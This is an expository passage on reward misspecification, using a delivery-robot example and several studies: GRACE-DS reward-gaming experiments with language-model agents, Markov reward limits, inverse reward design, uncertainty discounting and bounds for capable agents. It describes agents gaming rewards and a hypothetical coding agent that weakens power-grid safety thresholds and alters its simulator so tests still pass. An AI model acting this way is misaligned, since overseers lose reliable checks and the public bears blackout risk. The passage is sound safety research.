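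A stricter crash limit makes matters worse, because if the owner lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0005, only one of the four policies, Dump, meets it. Even under the old limit, the Lagrange multiplier that moved the robot from Fast to Medium in the third round would now move it from Fast to Dump.

The repair is to add a component that separates the two policies, such as a penalty of v for each parcel that nobody signs for. Changing the numbers can then change which policy ranks first. At w = 1,000, Medium still scores −5, but Dump's score falls from −0.5 to −0.5 − 14v, so Medium ranks first for any v above about 0.32.

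Designers can add components to the reward as well as change its weights, and language models can now write new ones, but somebody first has to notice that the parcels aren't arriving. A component that is already there may also stand in for the missing one. If the reward had a target for distance driven, a robot that dumped its parcels would miss it, at least until it learned to meet the target by circling the car park. Of the three kinds of fault that Pan and colleagues distinguished, only misweighting is purely a fault in the numbers.

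### Reweighting the GRACE-DS rewards

Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, checked whether their evidence of reward gaming depended on the weights they had chosen. In their test environment, a language-model agent receives a table of data and builds a program that predicts one column, such as which customers will leave a bank. While it works, it sees a reward made up of three parts:

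0.55 × predictive performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality

The environment subtracts penalties for bad practice and sets a step's reward to zero after a serious violation, such as using the answers as inputs. The finished program then gets a single score on hidden test data, with 0 matching a trivial baseline and 1 matching a reference solution.

Agents working normally averaged 0.754 on the hidden test. When the prompt told them to maximise the reward but did not name the criteria, their final reward rose by only 0.003 and their hidden-test average fell to 0.704. When the prompt also named the criteria, the reward still rose by only 0.014, and the hidden-test average fell to 0.715.

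Tsymbalov and colleagues then swapped the weights on performance and code quality and recalculated the reward for the same runs, leaving out the final submission. The reward-seeking agents still earned more reward, by 0.021 and 0.026, so the conclusion about gaming did not change.

That result concerns the diagnosis more than the repair, since new weights can't change what an agent has already done. A smaller experiment came closer to testing the repair. One model worked on five tasks under the default weights and 14 alternatives, including equal weights and each component alone. Average quality was 0.521 with the default weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others, and none of these overall differences could be distinguished from chance. However, the agents only read the reward as feedback, and an agent trained on it might respond more strongly to a change of weights.

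Within each task, the reward tracked hidden-test quality only weakly in all 15 settings. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.05 for code quality alone to 0.24 for performance alone, which suggests that the reward components missed much of what makes a program good.

### Rankings that no weights produce

Even a reward function with every relevant component may not be enough. Most reward functions that designers write are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked which tasks such a reward can express. Their standard is demanding, because it requires the expected return to rank all policies, including those that act at random, in the order the designer wants.

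For tasks with several objectives, they proved that a single Markov reward can do this only if the desired ranking is given by a weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out maximising the lowest of several scores and putting one objective strictly before another. It also rules out maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none does.

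The delivery robot shows that a weighted sum can fail to select the policy its owner wants. Suppose a policy called Careful makes 13.9 deliveries with a crash probability of 0.001. An owner who wants as many deliveries as possible within the crash limit of 0.01 prefers Medium, which makes 14. If the score is deliveries minus w times the crash probability, Medium beats Careful only when w is below 0.1 / 0.004 = 25 and beats Fast only when w is above 114, so no weight makes Medium score higher than both.

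A target of 14 with w = 1 puts Slow, Careful, Medium and Fast in the owner's order, but it no longer matches the owner's ranking once the robot may choose among them at random. Using Fast one day in ten and Medium on the other days averages 14.4 deliveries with a crash probability of 0.0085. This mixture ranks above Medium under the owner's rule but below it under the target score.

Some rankings that a weighted sum can't express are rankings that nobody would want on reflection. The owner's rule may be one of them, since many owners would give up a tenth of a delivery to cut the crash risk by four fifths, and would object to a mixture that concentrates danger on certain days. A hard limit can still be necessary, because a law or a contract may fix a threshold whatever the owner thinks of the trade-off.

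Skalse and Abate also consider a weaker standard, which requires only that one particular policy score highest. If that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, there is always a Markov reward that meets this standard. They prefer the stronger standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The weaker result is also of little help to someone tuning weights, since the reward that selects the policy may need a separate number for every state and action.

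Attitudes to risk are a different problem. Suppose a designer prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so an ordinary agent, which maximizes average return, takes it. Economists often model such caution by averaging a function of the return that flattens as the return grows, such as the square root. The certain option then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

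Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can produce a return equal to the square root, logarithm or any other curved function of an existing return across all possible trajectories. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all practical systems have, but the reason is easiest to see without discounting. Under the square root, the first unit of reward adds 1 to the return and the second adds only 0.41. But a Markov reward must give the same amount for the same action in the same state, however much reward the agent has already received.

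A designer can avoid this problem by adding the running total to the state, so that the reward can depend on it. Skalse and Abate allow a similar exception for tree-shaped environments. They object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and that the resulting reward would no longer encourage the same behaviour in other environments.

Their third class, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "Always be able to return to the start." Suppose the delivery robot must always be able to get back to its charger, which is at the top of a ramp. The robot can drive both up and down the ramp when the floor is dry, but only down when it is wet, so the bottom is acceptable on a dry day and forbidden on a wet one. For any single environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but no ordinary reward does so in every environment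 unless the task never really depended on what was possible. The supervisor in a two-layer controller could update the reward when the floor gets wet, but it would have to work out which places the robot can return from, and changing the weight on an existing component won't provide that information.

These limits are less troubling in practice than a missing component, because the designer knows what the requirement is. The remedy is to keep that requirement out of the weighted sum, and Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for handling constraints, strict priorities, risk aversion and some modal tasks.

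### Revising until the check passes

The robot that dumps parcels crashes less than any of the others, so checking for crashes does not reveal the problem. The owner learns of it when people ask where their parcels are.

Repeated revision makes a blind spot more dangerous. Suppose a check passes every safe policy and also passes 5% of unsafe ones, because it misses some kinds of harm. The designer keeps revising the reward and retraining until a policy passes. How far to trust that policy depends on how often revision produces a safe one:

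| Revised policies that are safe | Unsafe share after passing one check | Unsafe share after passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 31% | 2% |
| 1% | 83% | 20% |

In the last row, the designer needs about 17 revisions on average to get a pass, and the policy that passes is probably unsafe. A long series of failures suggests that safe policies are rare, so it should lower confidence in the policy that eventually passes. The table also assumes that revision produces policies without regard to the check. If the check's output feeds into the reward, training searches for policies that pass.

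Repeating a check on fresh data guards against luck, such as a policy happening to have no crashes in 300 runs. It doesn't help with failures the check can't detect, so a robot that dumps its parcels will pass the crash test every time. To catch those failures, the designer needs a held-out check that measures something else, such as a telephone survey of recipients. The last column of the table assumes that the two checks miss different failures. If both rely on the gate scanner, the second won't catch anything the first missed.

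A held-out check also loses its value if the designer keeps revising until that check passes too. *GRACE-DS* limits this by running the hidden test once per attempt. Its agents could consult a separate validation score during an attempt, and in the best-performing set-up they did so about five times per attempt. Their programs scored slightly higher on the hidden test than on validation, by 0.023, so this much reuse did no visible harm. But the hidden test measured the same kind of accuracy on new data, so it could have exposed a validation score that was due to luck, but not a kind of error that both tests ignored.

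A capable agent might also change the tests used to check its work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. There are fewer outages and the tests pass, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

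The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a held-out check has to be out of the agent's reach. Tsymbalov and colleagues kept their test answers outside the agents' workspace and restored protected data if an agent altered it. In 120 runs, the prompt told agents to care only about reward and to deliberately avoid solving the task. No agent in those runs tried to alter the data, reach the answers or do anything else forbidden, so the runs don't show how well the barriers would have held.

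### Reading the reward as evidence

In all of these revisions, the designer treats the current reward as correct until a check fails. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as weak evidence in situations where the designer never tested it.

The program by He and Dragan used this idea to choose test situations for a designer. Here the robot itself uses it, to work out how plausible each candidate w for the true weights is, given the weights ŵ that the designer wrote:

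P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. The vector φ counts what the robot does in training when it follows ŵ, for instance how many cells of grass and dirt it crosses, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour if w is correct. As before, β is how careful the robot assumes the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over the other rewards the designer could have written, so that a candidate does not become more probable just by assigning a high value to every behaviour.

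If the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava, the count for lava is zero, and candidate reward functions that differ only in their weight on lava fit the evidence equally well. The robot's estimate of the weight on grass is then fairly certain, but its estimate for lava is completely uncertain, even if the designer's reward gives lava a weight of 0.

It then has to act on that uncertainty. Say that reaching the goal earns 10 and each cell costs 1. One route crosses four cells, including one of lava, and a detour crosses eight. If the candidate weights on lava are −20, 0 and 20, the two routes compare as follows:

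| Route | Lava at −20 | Lava at 0 | Lava at 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through lava | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximised average reward across the candidate reward functions would still drive through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had theirs choose the route with the best worst-case reward. The worst case depends on each candidate's zero point. They got the best results by measuring reward relative to the robot's behaviour in training.

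"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In a variant, two sensors had always agreed in training, but one registered lava as the goal and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot, which used inverse reward design, went to the goal that both sensors recognised.

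In the harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or goal. The designer's reward then depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. This made it harder for the robot to infer which rewards the designer might have meant.

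This partly addresses the problem of missing components, since the designer in the harder version had forgotten that lava might exist. It works only if the robot's observations contain something that distinguishes the danger, and if the true reward is close to one of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot is wary of everything new, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected that it would use its uncertainty better by asking the designer questions.

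The method would not stop the robot from dumping parcels if it was already doing so in training. The method assumes that the designer's reward led to good behavior in training, so it would treat the dumping as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Discounting rewards that people dispute

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* takes a simpler approach, in which an agent trusts a high value less when its estimates of that value, or people's ratings, disagree. It scores an action as

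J = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

Five separate estimators predict the action's long-term value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_m. Three annotators' ratings have standard deviation σ_h, and λ sets how heavily the agent discounts uncertain values. With the paper's settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the formula reduces to μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h). An action with μ = 4, σ_m = 0.2 and σ_h = 1.25 scores 1.63. Another with μ = 3, σ_m = 0.1 and σ_h = 0.2 scores 2.31, so the agent chooses the second action because its value is less disputed, even though it is lower.

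The main tests used grids with a goal worth 10 and "trap" cells that paid 4 but counted as failures. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard deep learning agent entered traps 4,289.5 times in its last 100 episodes, against 274 for the new method, a reduction of 93.6%. Three more conservative algorithms did no better than the standard one. On a smaller grid, removing parts of the method showed what each contributed:

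| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured but not used to discount | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by estimators' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

The experiment used simulated annotators, one of whom gave much noisier ratings in the traps than elsewhere (a standard deviation of 1.0 against 0.2). It therefore shows that the agent can use disagreement when it occurs in the traps, but not that real people would disagree there. If every annotator judged the delivery robot by the scanner's log, they would all approve of dumping, and the formula would barely discount it.

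Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Another table gives 10 trap visits, instead of 274, for the method on a 10 × 10 grid with three traps. On the small grid, the method's average true return was −4.0, exactly the total for an agent that takes 40 steps at −0.1 each and never reaches the goal. Yet its observed return of 9.1 is about what an agent would get by going directly to the goal, so it is unclear how often the agent completed its task. The paper also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but by its own definition the gap is 13.1, which is still much smaller than the 77.6 for ordinary learning.

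The formula also works badly for negative values, which are often found in rewards built from penalties. Dividing a negative value by a larger number moves it towards zero, so more disagreement raises the score. With the same disagreements as before, an action valued at −4 scores −1.63 and one valued at −3 scores −2.31, so the agent prefers the worse and more disputed action. The paper's proof that uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values. Anyone using the method with crash penalties would need to change the formula first.

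### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund and colleagues argue that fixing an objective in advance fails for sufficiently capable agents. They focus on what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A designer who wants a cure for cancer but doesn't know how to find one has to use such an objective.

Marklund and colleagues start from two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with random settings, which falls over and does little harm. The second is an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward. Because it is competent, it could rearrange everything in pursuit of that reward, and the result would probably be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between these two baselines.

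They then ask how much information about people's true preferences a reward must contain for a perfectly capable agent to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here ε is a small number slightly above the value the agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary reward. The bracket grows as good outcomes become harder to reach by accident. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome named in advance, when that outcome is the easiest one to bring about. If p is tiny, identifying one good outcome is not enough, because it will probably be impossible. The reward has to rank roughly 1/p alternatives correctly.

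With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the bracket is 2.3 and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Changing ten weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, can convey at most 320 bits. If the bound is even roughly right, adjusting weights could supply only a negligible part of the information the reward needs.

But 290 megabytes is not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying just one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the list might include millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, ε would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The conclusion that a safe reward is out of reach depends on good outcomes being that rare, or on p being much smaller than one in a billion.

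It also depends on these assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its reward.
- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment.
- The true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.
- Which outcomes are achievable has nothing to do with which are good.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. People don't state preferences by listing complete histories of the world. A rule such as "keep the hospital's power on" covers an immense number of histories, and a model trained on human writing has already received a lot of information about such rules. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of the result in which similar outcomes share the same value. They argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes tend to be achievable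 or impossible together. They still assume that the value of one group of outcomes gives the agent no information about the value of another, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

They acknowledge that a designer can usually patch a reward once a failure is found, but claim that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They also note that many current systems stop training early and then run with fixed parameters, so these systems don't explicitly maximise an objective in use. The theorem leaves open whether they could behave as if they did.

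One remedy they propose is to limit capability. They prove that even a reward with very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if the agent optimises it weakly enough and the policies that look equally good at the outset differ in true value. In practice, developers can keep a policy close to a trusted one, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in their traffic simulation, or stop training early. Both methods give up some of what a more capable agent could achieve.

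The other remedy is to keep learning what people want while the agent works. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn about preferences from its surroundings. This kind of revision can change any part of the objective, whereas a controller that only adjusts weights and targets can't add what is missing. Marklund and colleagues propose this as a possible remedy but have not proved that it prevents catastrophe. In the power grid case, an engineer would have to find the altered simulator before the blackout.
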